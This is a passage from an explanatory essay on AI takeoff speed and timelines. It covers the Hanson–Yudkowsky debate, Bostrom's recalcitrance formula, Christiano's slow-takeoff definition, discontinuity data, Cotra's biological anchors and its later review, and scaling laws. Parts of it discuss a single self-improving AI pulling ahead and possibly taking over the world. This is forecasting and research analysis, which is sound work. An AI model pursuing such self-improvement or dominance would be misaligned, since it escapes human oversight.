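| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 909 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 6.3 years |

The industrial doubling time comes from fitting a curve, and the actual economy has grown more slowly. Hanson usually uses a doubling time of 15 years, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has studied long-run growth, notes that output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth sped up by another 60 to 250 times, in line with the earlier speed-ups, a 15-year doubling time would fall to about three weeks to three months.

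Hanson's forecasts of the next doubling time vary. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, on a mailing list in June 1998, he put it between one month and four years. In the 2008 debate he said a week to a month, after a transition of a few years at most. These forecasts generalise from only two transitions between three growth modes, and the early data are mostly guesswork. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller of the same history conceded that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. Hanson allowed for this by giving a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

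Both men expected something most economists would find astonishing. In Hanson's version, the whole economy starts doubling every month or so, with many firms trading and copying, and no part of it gets far ahead.

They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating a trend after its cause has changed. He argued that the pace of improvement in computer chips depended on how fast human engineers think, so minds running a million times faster ought to change it. Hanson answered that everything is new at some point, and that people can only understand new things with concepts they have tested elsewhere. He thought the right starting point was economists' decades of research on which kinds of change raise growth rates, and he repeated this in *Foom Debate, Again*. He also distrusted simple feedback equations, because a model of two things that speed each other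 up can produce infinite growth if it leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of such loops usually add up to steady exponential growth.

Hanson's point about equations is strong, and it applies to much of the later modelling. But the dispute is about what happens when the researchers themselves improve quickly, and his historical record contains no such period.

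### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to restate the argument in terms an economist could test. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking ability an AI gains by using its present ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky described three possibilities and gave each a value of *k*.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose returns grow only with the logarithm of the work put in, because the easy discoveries are made first. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains about 6.908 units. It adds those to its effort, and the gain rises to 6.915. The gain barely changes in the next round, so self-improvement has effectively stopped.

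If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", a view Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. Growth rises gradually as AIs take over more of the world's mental work, and no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the total. The third possibility is an intelligence explosion, with *k* well above 1 and short delays. Yudkowsky's main evidence for it was evolutionary: natural selection did not take exponentially more time to get from early human ancestors to modern people, so returns apparently didn't collapse during that period.

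The paper also addresses Hanson's question of how far one project could lead. Yudkowsky pointed out that China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could catch up by importing knowledge that already existed. Chimpanzees never caught up with human ancestors, because useful genes did not cross between the species. Whether trailing AI projects could catch up depends on how easily one AI can use another's improvements. A lead can grow if designs are very different and companies keep their methods secret, but improvements will spread through sale and publication if the designs are similar.

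Very high returns would override all of this. A seven-day lead over the nearest rival matters little in an ordinary industry, but it would be an enormous advantage if the most important advances took three days. Yudkowsky leaned towards a single winner mainly for this reason. However, Hanson's arguments, and the fact that computer chess had improved faster once programmers shared their code, had moved him "significantly" towards thinking a many-sided takeoff was at least conceivable.

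He also argued that the process could begin well before the point Good had supposed, when an AI surpassed people at everything. His middle estimate for the starting point was an AI much better than an automatic program optimiser but well short of a sped-up John von Neumann, the mathematician and computing pioneer. The paper gives no measured value of *k* for AI, and it ends by calling the subject an open problem.

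### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wider audience and reduced it to one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of it.

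Suppose the AI has passed the crossover and its optimisation power simply equals its intelligence, *I*. What happens next depends on recalcitrance.

**Constant recalcitrance.** If recalcitrance stays at a fixed value *c*, then:

dI/dt = I/c, so I = I₀ e^(t/c)

This is exponential growth. If intelligence starts at 1 and *c* is one year, intelligence doubles about every eight months and reaches 1,000 after 6.9 years.

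**Falling recalcitrance.** If a smarter system is also easier to improve, so that recalcitrance is *c*/*I*, then:

dI/dt = I²/c, so I = I₀ ÷ (1 − I₀t/c)

With the same starting values, the first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Intelligence passes 1,000 about nine hours before the end of the first year, when it becomes infinite. Yudkowsky's 1996 series follows the same halving pattern.

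Recalcitrance could also rise. If it rose in direct proportion to intelligence, the two would cancel out and the AI would gain the same amount each year, with no explosion. The formula shows how much depends on recalcitrance, but it can't show which case is real, because it is nearly a definition and nobody can measure recalcitrance apart from the progress it is supposed to explain.

Bostrom also described a moderate takeoff, between the slow and fast ones. It would last months or years, according to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would leave time for new institutions and political argument, while a fast one would leave hardly any time for people to respond. He considered it likely that a takeoff, if it happened, would be explosive.

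### Christiano's slow takeoff

Christiano brought the argument back from machines to the economy. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and his short post *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he called a takeoff slow if world output completed a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one along the way.

Doubling world output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with an average of under 4% between 2000 and 2019. A "slow" takeoff therefore means several years of growth at about five times the recent pace, followed by a year in which the world produces twice as much as the year before. This would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

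Christiano expected growth to speed up across the whole economy because he thought merely very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. If the best system could make the economy grow by 100% a year, a somewhat worse one should already have made it grow by perhaps 50%, and he expected the two to be years apart, not months. Companies have a strong incentive to build and sell the weaker system as soon as it is profitable. By the time anyone has an AI that could take over the world, other people should have AIs nearly as good, in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

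Past economic growth mostly fits the gradual pattern. AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to past world output and found that output had almost always doubled over some period of 4*n* years before it first doubled in *n* years. The exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when the figures are least reliable.

World output may be a poor measure of AI progress, though. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily yet have little effect on world output until just before it dominates. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and its contribution quadruples every year while everything else stands still. World output would rise by only half in the first four and a half years, then double in the next year. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although AI's contribution grew at the same rate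 throughout. Regulation, or owners who keep their best systems for internal use, could delay the economic effects further.

### How often does technology jump?

Yudkowsky's picture is more plausible if big jumps are common in technology. The most thorough attempt to check is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020. The researchers looked for inventions with a reputation for sudden progress, chose measures such as the height of buildings or the speed of Atlantic crossings, and gathered historical data. They then extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early each new record came. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made a century's progress in that time, a discontinuity of 95 years.

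They called a jump substantial if it was more than 10 years and large if it was more than 100. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the 14 large and robust jumps to ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile. Such jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in the trends. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. These figures are closer to an upper limit than an average, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

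The atomic bomb is the most striking case and the closest to Yudkowsky's analogy. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Grace lists several possible reasons: a newly discovered source of energy, much higher spending, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material. Even so, the study found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

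Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first flew the whole way and the record speed rose about fourfold at once. Similarly, if AI's research skills improved smoothly but were of little use until it could run a whole project unaided, the pace of research might jump at that point. Someone tracking the underlying skill could predict the jump, as Grace notes for missiles.

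Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a substantial jump. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the boom in deep learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. These are only two trends, though, and both measure narrow skills.

In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. This finding may be more relevant to an intelligence explosion because, if it holds up, a sudden jump in AI would be a warning of faster progress to come. Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. Extrapolation can also mislead. The size of British warships followed a curve that, if extended, reached infinity in the late 1860s. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, about five times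 as heavy as any earlier ship, appeared about a decade earlier and lost money for years. By many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for forty years.

The study addresses only half of the dispute, because it measures how far an invention departs from a trend but provides little evidence about whether the inventor keeps the advantage.

### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question in 2021, in online conversations that LessWrong published that November. Christiano trusted trends in fields where many people compete for large rewards, because someone has usually found the easy improvements already. Yudkowsky replied that history is full of important ideas that most people ignored until they worked. He also thought that a smooth curve could hide what people care about, because researchers could predict how a language model's error rate would fall with more computing power,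 but not which new abilities would come with it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed even about what "slow" implies. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, since weaker systems change the world before a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky considered this misleading because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the largest effects to be further from now than he did. In his version of the graph, the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast one peaks and reaches the same height afterwards.

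Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to agree on a bet, because their views predict similar things until near the end. They settled on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought more likely than Christiano did. The bet tests whether progress surprises people who extrapolate from past trends, and only indirectly whether one AI will pull ahead of the others.

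### What each side makes of later progress

All three men have seen later events as support for their own views. In 2017 Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go and surpassed earlier champion programs within days. It had a fairly simple, general design and learned without human games, which he took as evidence against Hanson's view that AI would need vast amounts of accumulated content. He later said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. Hanson answered that a leap in one game is little evidence about progress across the whole field.

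In a later statement quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson still expects the economy to move to a much faster growth mode, most likely because of AI. He expects the transition to take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch problems. Christiano wrote in 2022 that AI would gradually get better at improving itself, by doing research much as people do, with no crucial threshold at which it suddenly became able to do so. The growing share of code that AI writes at companies such as Anthropic fits that description better than the scenario of a single machine in a basement. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that GPT-4 was smarter than he had expected its method to produce.

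Neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw the kind of AI that arrived. Hanson expected computer copies of human brains to come first, and Yudkowsky expected an AI built on deep insights that could rewrite its own source code. One reader of *Hard Takeoff* came closer, suggesting that an AI's code would be short and already well optimised, and that its mind would consist of a huge mass of learned numbers. The reader thought such an AI might find itself as hard to understand as people find their own brains, but could still build a better successor.

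It is too early to judge much by Christiano's measure, because world output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one. His definition also makes a slow takeoff hard to reconcile with short timelines. If AI could double the economy in 2030, a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year from 2026 onwards, far faster than the world economy is growing now. One participant on LessWrong recalled Christiano saying that human-level AI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

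## How much computing power would human-level AI need?

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the shape of AI progress but did not agree on how much compute human-level AI would take. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had estimated this in a 2020 report on "biological anchors". Moravec and Kurzweil had earlier estimated the compute needed to run something like a brain, whereas Cotra estimated the far larger amount needed to train one and then asked when a company could afford it.

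Her target was "transformative AI", a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a model that could do almost all the work of a remote employee, which is close to human-level AI.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra started from an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by about one signal a second and one FLOP a signal gives 10¹⁵, near the middle of that range. As Scott Alexander explains in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, she then multiplied by ten, to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, because engineered devices often do worse than their natural counterparts. A Japanese supercomputer could already do ten times as much in 2020, so hardware existed that could run such a model, though none could train it.

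A model of that size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, compared with about 10¹¹ in GPT-3. To estimate the cost of training it, Cotra used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size and the data it needs:

training compute ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP × H

H is the "effective horizon" in seconds, or roughly how much experience the model needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. The result of playing a slot machine is known in a second, while it might take ten years to find out how well a new company does. A long task doesn't necessarily have a long horizon. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, pointed out in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that an AI trained to write a good next sentence might write a whole essay by repeating that step. Technical reviewers found the horizon the most contentious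 part of the analysis. Cotra covered the uncertainty with three ranges of horizon, which together run from one second to about 32 years.

She also tried three estimates that don't depend on a brain-sized network:

- **Lifetime.** A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what GPT-3 took. Cotra raised the median to 10²⁸, partly because lower figures implied that a program already trained to play the video game StarCraft might well have been transformative.
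- **Genome.** The human genome holds about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. If each counts as a parameter, and the horizon is years because a genome proves itself only over a life, training takes about 10³³ FLOP.
- **Evolution.** Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with some 10²⁰ alive at a time. Cotra gave each the computing power of a nematode worm, 10⁵ FLOP a second, and got 10⁴¹ FLOP in all.

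| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

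The medians come from a summary by Epoch AI and the weights from Alexander's review. Epoch AI has the weights for the shortest and longest horizons the other way around, with 15% for the shortest and 20% for the longest. The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest. When Cotra released the work on LessWrong as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

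### From a training run to a year

To turn a compute requirement into a date, Cotra projected three trends. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the output of the world's largest economy.

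Suppose human-level AI needs 10³³ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. A dollar then bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the training run would have cost $10 quadrillion. If algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, the gap closes like this:

| Year | Compute needed (FLOP) | Price of compute (2020 = 1) | Cost of the training run | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10³³ | 1 | $10 quadrillion | Over $1 million |
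| 2030 | 6 × 10³¹ | 1/16 | $39 trillion | $5.7 billion |
| 2040 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 1/256 | $153 billion | $181 billion |

The budget overtakes the cost shortly before 2040. This calculation leaves out Cotra's limits on how far algorithms could improve. With the same trends, a requirement a thousand times larger would move the date only to about 2050, even though the budget would reach its ceiling in the early 2040s. As with Moravec's forecasts, a large error about the brain moves the date fairly little, but an error in a growth rate can matter more because it compounds every year.

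Cotra's full model combined all the anchors and gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. Alexander changed the weights, the budget ceiling and several growth rates, and the median moved only to about 2065. The small shift made the model look more robust than it was, because he had assumed both faster progress in algorithms and slower progress in hardware, and the two changes partly cancelled out.

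### Cotra's revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She did so mainly because she now thought it would be enough for AI to automate most AI research, since it could then help build everything else. For example, if people working alone would need ten more years to develop an AI scientist, AI that made their work ten times faster would cut that to one year.

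The lower target also reduced the computing power needed for training. Researchers can train a coding model on short tasks with plenty of examples, and the model can speed up AI research without learning unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person does. Cotra had previously thought that learning that efficiently might require training with very long horizons.

She also revised her forecast because compute in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed, and because deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years. Finally, she expected profitable early systems to attract more money for research and to do some of the research themselves, which added part of the feedback claim to a forecast based on scale.

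### Do brains tell us anything about machines?

Yudkowsky criticized the original report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue between himself and real and imaginary forecasters. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute a mind takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate the available compute from a graph, but their predictions are useless because they know almost nothing about the compute a mind would need.

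Yudkowsky compared the anchors to a forecast based on electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive when computers could draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thought they use computation just as differently, and that the anchors sound more plausible only because people understand that difference less.

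He also objected to treating new ideas as if they only reduced, at a steady rate, the compute needed to get the same result. On that view, he argued, researchers with the techniques of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, by using about 8 to 16 times as much compute, which he thought was plainly false. Since knowledge of how to build AI tends to grow, he expected estimates like Cotra's to be too high, and AI to arrive well before 2050.

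Karnofsky replied that he would have taken a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily with power use and had shown insect-like abilities at about the power level of an insect. AI had followed that pattern with computing power. He also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that some new approach would replace deep learning by 2040. And if Cotra's brute-force route would work, the computing power it needs is a rough upper limit, because anyone who finds a route that needs less will get there sooner.

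Other replies, which Alexander collected in *Biological Anchors*, addressed the Go example. Mark Xu, a LessWrong commenter, suggested that more compute improves any algorithm only within a certain range, and that new algorithms matter largely because they can use more compute. Carl Shulman, a researcher, argued that people tend to find such algorithms once they have enough compute to experiment with.

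According to Christiano's figures for chess, modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute, while modern hardware would have made the winning amount of compute more than a thousand times cheaper. Hardware progress therefore mattered more for matching the 1995 winner, but software progress mattered more for reaching a 2015 level of play, which 1995 software could not do on any realistic amount of hardware. This supports the part of Yudkowsky's objection that says there is no single exchange rate between better algorithms and more compute, because the rate depends on how hard the task is.

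Finally, Yudkowsky argued that a 2020 report's forecast of about 2050 fits "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Matthew Barnett checked past forecasts and found only a loose fit. After he excluded predictions later than 2100, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Even a perfect fit would be a reason to distrust forecasters in general, not evidence of a flaw in this calculation.

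Alexander mildly sided with Cotra. He reasoned that natural and engineered systems usually differ in efficiency by a few factors of ten, which a model this broad can allow for. But her predicted dates were so close to what he already believed that they hardly changed his mind.

### How the inputs turned out

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) revisited the forecast, using John Crox's 2025 comparison of it with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on the growth of spending and the falling price of compute. Her estimate for algorithms was far too low, since she expected them to improve by about 30% a year and they improved about threefold. Overall, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she had forecast.

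That difference is enough to explain the late date. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, so a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP is about a trillion times as much. Closing that gap takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, and under 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra, who wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. It measured progress since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. By 2019, other networks could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed it would halve only every two or three years because she expected progress on a general task to be harder. But even halving every 16 months is only about a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so most of the error came from relying on AlexNet. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks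 than on old, easy ones, which is consistent with Christiano's chess example.

Her spending forecast looks more accurate than the alternatives. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with those of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, from a 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2024 was $35 million, and their forecasts for later years implied that spending would double only about every eight years. Epoch AI has since found that spending grew about 3.5-fold a year.

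Alexander concluded that the method was sound and that one bad parameter had ruined the result. A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, made a sharper criticism, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's figures are supposed to describe what AI would need with 2020 algorithms, but she judged how far machines fall short of brains partly from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If algorithms improve threefold a year, twenty years of progress changes the requirement by a factor of 3.5 billion, so the year matters a great deal, and correcting the growth rate doesn't settle which year the estimate describes.

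Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He was right that 2050 was probably too late. But he also suspected that GPT's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, and language models have since gone much further. Developers have also added new training methods and let models reason for longer before answering, so this progress is not a test of scale alone. Still, Alexander found no change in method as large as the ones Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

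### The gap between partial and full automation

Cotra's original model assumes that AI has no effect on the three trends until it reaches human level. Davidson's compute-centric model drops that assumption and adds a second compute requirement, for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson estimated a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between the two requirements. In Alexander's account of the model, human-level AI requires 10³⁵ FLOP, so AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10³¹ FLOP.

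Nobody has measured this gap. Cotra's anchors suggest it could be wide, since her medians for the shortest and longest horizons differ by a factor of 100,000, and an economy includes both quick tasks and projects that take years. It could also be narrow, if the same general ability is enough for most jobs.

AI that does part of the work speeds up the crossing through all three trends. It earns money, which pays for larger training runs, and it helps people design better chips and algorithms. The tasks it can't do limit the speedup. If AI does half the steps of a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes twice as fast. If AI does 80%, it goes five times as fast.

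A calculation much cruder than Davidson's model shows the effect. Suppose that each year compute grows 3.6-fold and algorithms improve threefold, and that AI speeds up only the work on algorithms. Suppose also that each tenfold rise in effective compute lets AI do another 20% of that work.

| Effective compute (20% mark = 1) | Share of research AI does | Speed of algorithm research | Time to the next tenfold rise |
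|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.25 times | 10.4 months |
| 10 | 40% | 1.7 times | 8.9 months |
| 100 | 60% | 2.5 times | 6.9 months |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5 times | 4.1 months |

The crossing takes about 30 months, compared with 46 without help from AI. Davidson's full model, which has sixteen main parameters, gives about three years.

The second requirement lets the model forecast the speed of the takeoff as well as dates. The length of the takeoff is the distance between the two requirements divided by the growth rate, which rises during the takeoff. The feedback also brings the arrival date forward. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Davidson's additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and the model gave 2030 when Crox used Epoch AI's growth rates.

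The estimate of takeoff length is only as reliable as the estimate of the gap. At 10.7-fold growth a year and with no help from AI, a hundredfold gap takes about two years to cross and a millionfold gap takes about six. The three-year figure covers only the approach to human-level AI. Progress after that depends on whether research keeps producing improvements once AI does all of it.

### Is enough compute enough?

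Both models assume that human-level AI will arrive if developers apply enough effective compute to methods like today's. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that a large but not astronomical amount would be enough with 2020 techniques.

Alexander illustrated the risk with a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, extends the trend in the size of ships, and concludes that people will have spaceships once ships are as big as the Moon. Cotra answers this kind of objection by arguing that compute can partly replace understanding. With enough compute, developers could rerun something like evolution, just as a computer could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible game. If an insight were missing, human-level AI would then need more compute but would still be possible. This argument supports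 the top of her range better than the middle, where developers would need methods far more efficient than evolution.

Karnofsky raised the more practical problem that developers must also find a way to give an AI an enormous number of attempts at the task they want it to learn. This is easy for next-word prediction but may be prohibitively hard for original science. One reader of Cotra's draft argued that her framework can handle such obstacles, because anyone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement. However, a requirement that can be raised to cover any obstacle is hard to prove wrong. The reader also compared the framework to climate scientists' models, but Karnofsky was more cautious, noting that many experts have worked on those models for decades.

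It is even hard to tell how far AI has come on Cotra's scale. Frontier training runs have grown since GPT-3 to around 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, that is equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, which exceeds only the human lifetime anchor. If they have improved tenfold a year, the guess in the Epoch AI essay on software progress, it is equivalent to about 10³³ FLOP, which already matches the genome anchor.

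## Does human-level intelligence appear once a system is large enough?

Cotra and Davidson each estimated a scale threshold, the amount of effective compute at which human-level AI would arrive, but people mean different things by such a threshold. General intelligence might appear within a narrow range of sizes, with little warning. Or abilities might appear one at a time over a very wide range, with "human level" only a label for the point at which enough of them have appeared. Either possibility would fit a forecast like Cotra's, but the period before an intelligence explosion would look quite different in each case.

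### Chimpanzees and humans

The oldest support for a sharp threshold comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, yet only humans have achieved things like landing on the Moon. If the difference in size explains the difference in ability, a similar increase in compute might take an AI from animal-like to human-level ability, and developers now manage a fivefold increase in about a year. Good's guess that a superhuman machine would cost only twice as much as a human-level one follows similar logic.

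Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff but rejects this use of the comparison. He thinks most of the difference between the species is in the brain's algorithms. He argues that if an early human ancestor's brain had only needed to be four times larger, evolution should have produced people much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. He also points out that John von Neumann did far more science than an average person with a brain less than twice as large. He considers forecasts based on hardware alone pointless, because "there is no calculable constant threshold to be crossed".

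He does think the fossils count against theories in which every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since human intelligence did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. Brains also grew while their algorithms were improving. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if extra neurons had been of little use, a more efficient brain would have shrunk. Better algorithms apparently made extra hardware more valuable, and something similar may be true of AI.

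*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply at length. He argues that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Those abilities had little to do with a chimpanzee's survival, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused for millions of years. AI developers constantly look for useful abilities and should find such changes early. The AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would then already be a fairly good researcher, and the step to human level would be much smaller.

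A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepted that such changes must have existed, since humans evolved, and asked whether people will overlook similar changes to AI. They might, because Christiano's argument works best when developers train directly for the ability in question. Language models first learned arithmetic and translation as by-products of predicting text, so their developers had little advantage over evolution in anticipating those abilities.

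Culture complicates the comparison further, because much of the human advantage comes from language, writing and large populations. One person raised alone would not get to the Moon either. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this makes the human case a poor guide to AI. Animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, so a huge gain became available once people could pass knowledge on. He says AI training has no similar gain waiting, because models already learn from what people have written. Yudkowsky considered a possible answer, that people may be only 1% of the way across the communication threshold, since they can't copy skills directly between brains as AIs could. Brain size, algorithms, language and population all changed together in a single lineage, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

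### The scaling hypothesis

Language models offered a cleaner test because developers could enlarge one without changing its design. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had much the same architecture as GPT-2 but 117 times as many parameters, 175 billion in all. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, but it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

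The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as evidence for an idea that most AI researchers then dismissed. Its strong form is that once developers have an architecture that scales well, they can keep training larger networks on more varied data, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Gwern attributed a weaker form to DeepMind, in which large networks are necessary but researchers must also invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind.

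The argument for the strong form is that a model must understand more and more to keep improving its predictions. Early in training, it learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then grammar. Each step reduces the error by less than the one before but requires more understanding. Always choosing the right pronoun for "Janelle", instead of guessing between "he" and "she", would reduce a model's error by less than 0.02 bits per character. People's error is about 0.7 bits per character, and that of a good model in Gwern's illustration was still more than 0.4 higher. Gwern argued that closing this small gap would take nearly everything people think of as intelligence, such as keeping track of who is dead or seeing where an argument is going.

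Gwern admitted to finding this argument unconvincing before GPT-3. A perfect predictor of human text would have to be intelligent, but training one might require more text than exists, or a network many orders of magnitude too large to build. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern because its error kept decreasing along the expected curve.

### What the scaling laws predict

That curve came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. With the best use of a given amount of compute, C, they found:

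loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

C is in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the formula predicts a loss of about 1.76. With a thousand times as much compute, the loss would fall to 1.25, and the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 17% to 29%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute because the exponent is small.

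Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

No model can get its loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on far more text.

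| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (about 6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Chinchilla's predicted loss is less than 3% lower, but its score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, was about 7 percentage points higher. Neither formula has a term for history questions, programming or scientific judgement, so nobody could have worked out that difference, or which subjects would improve, even from the exact losses.

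Gwern calculated how far a thousandfold increase would reduce GPT-3's loss, but also couldn't say what new abilities this would bring, writing "I don't know." Gwern claimed that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but the two figures seem to be in different units, and on a common scale the loss fell by about a quarter. If so, GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern thought.

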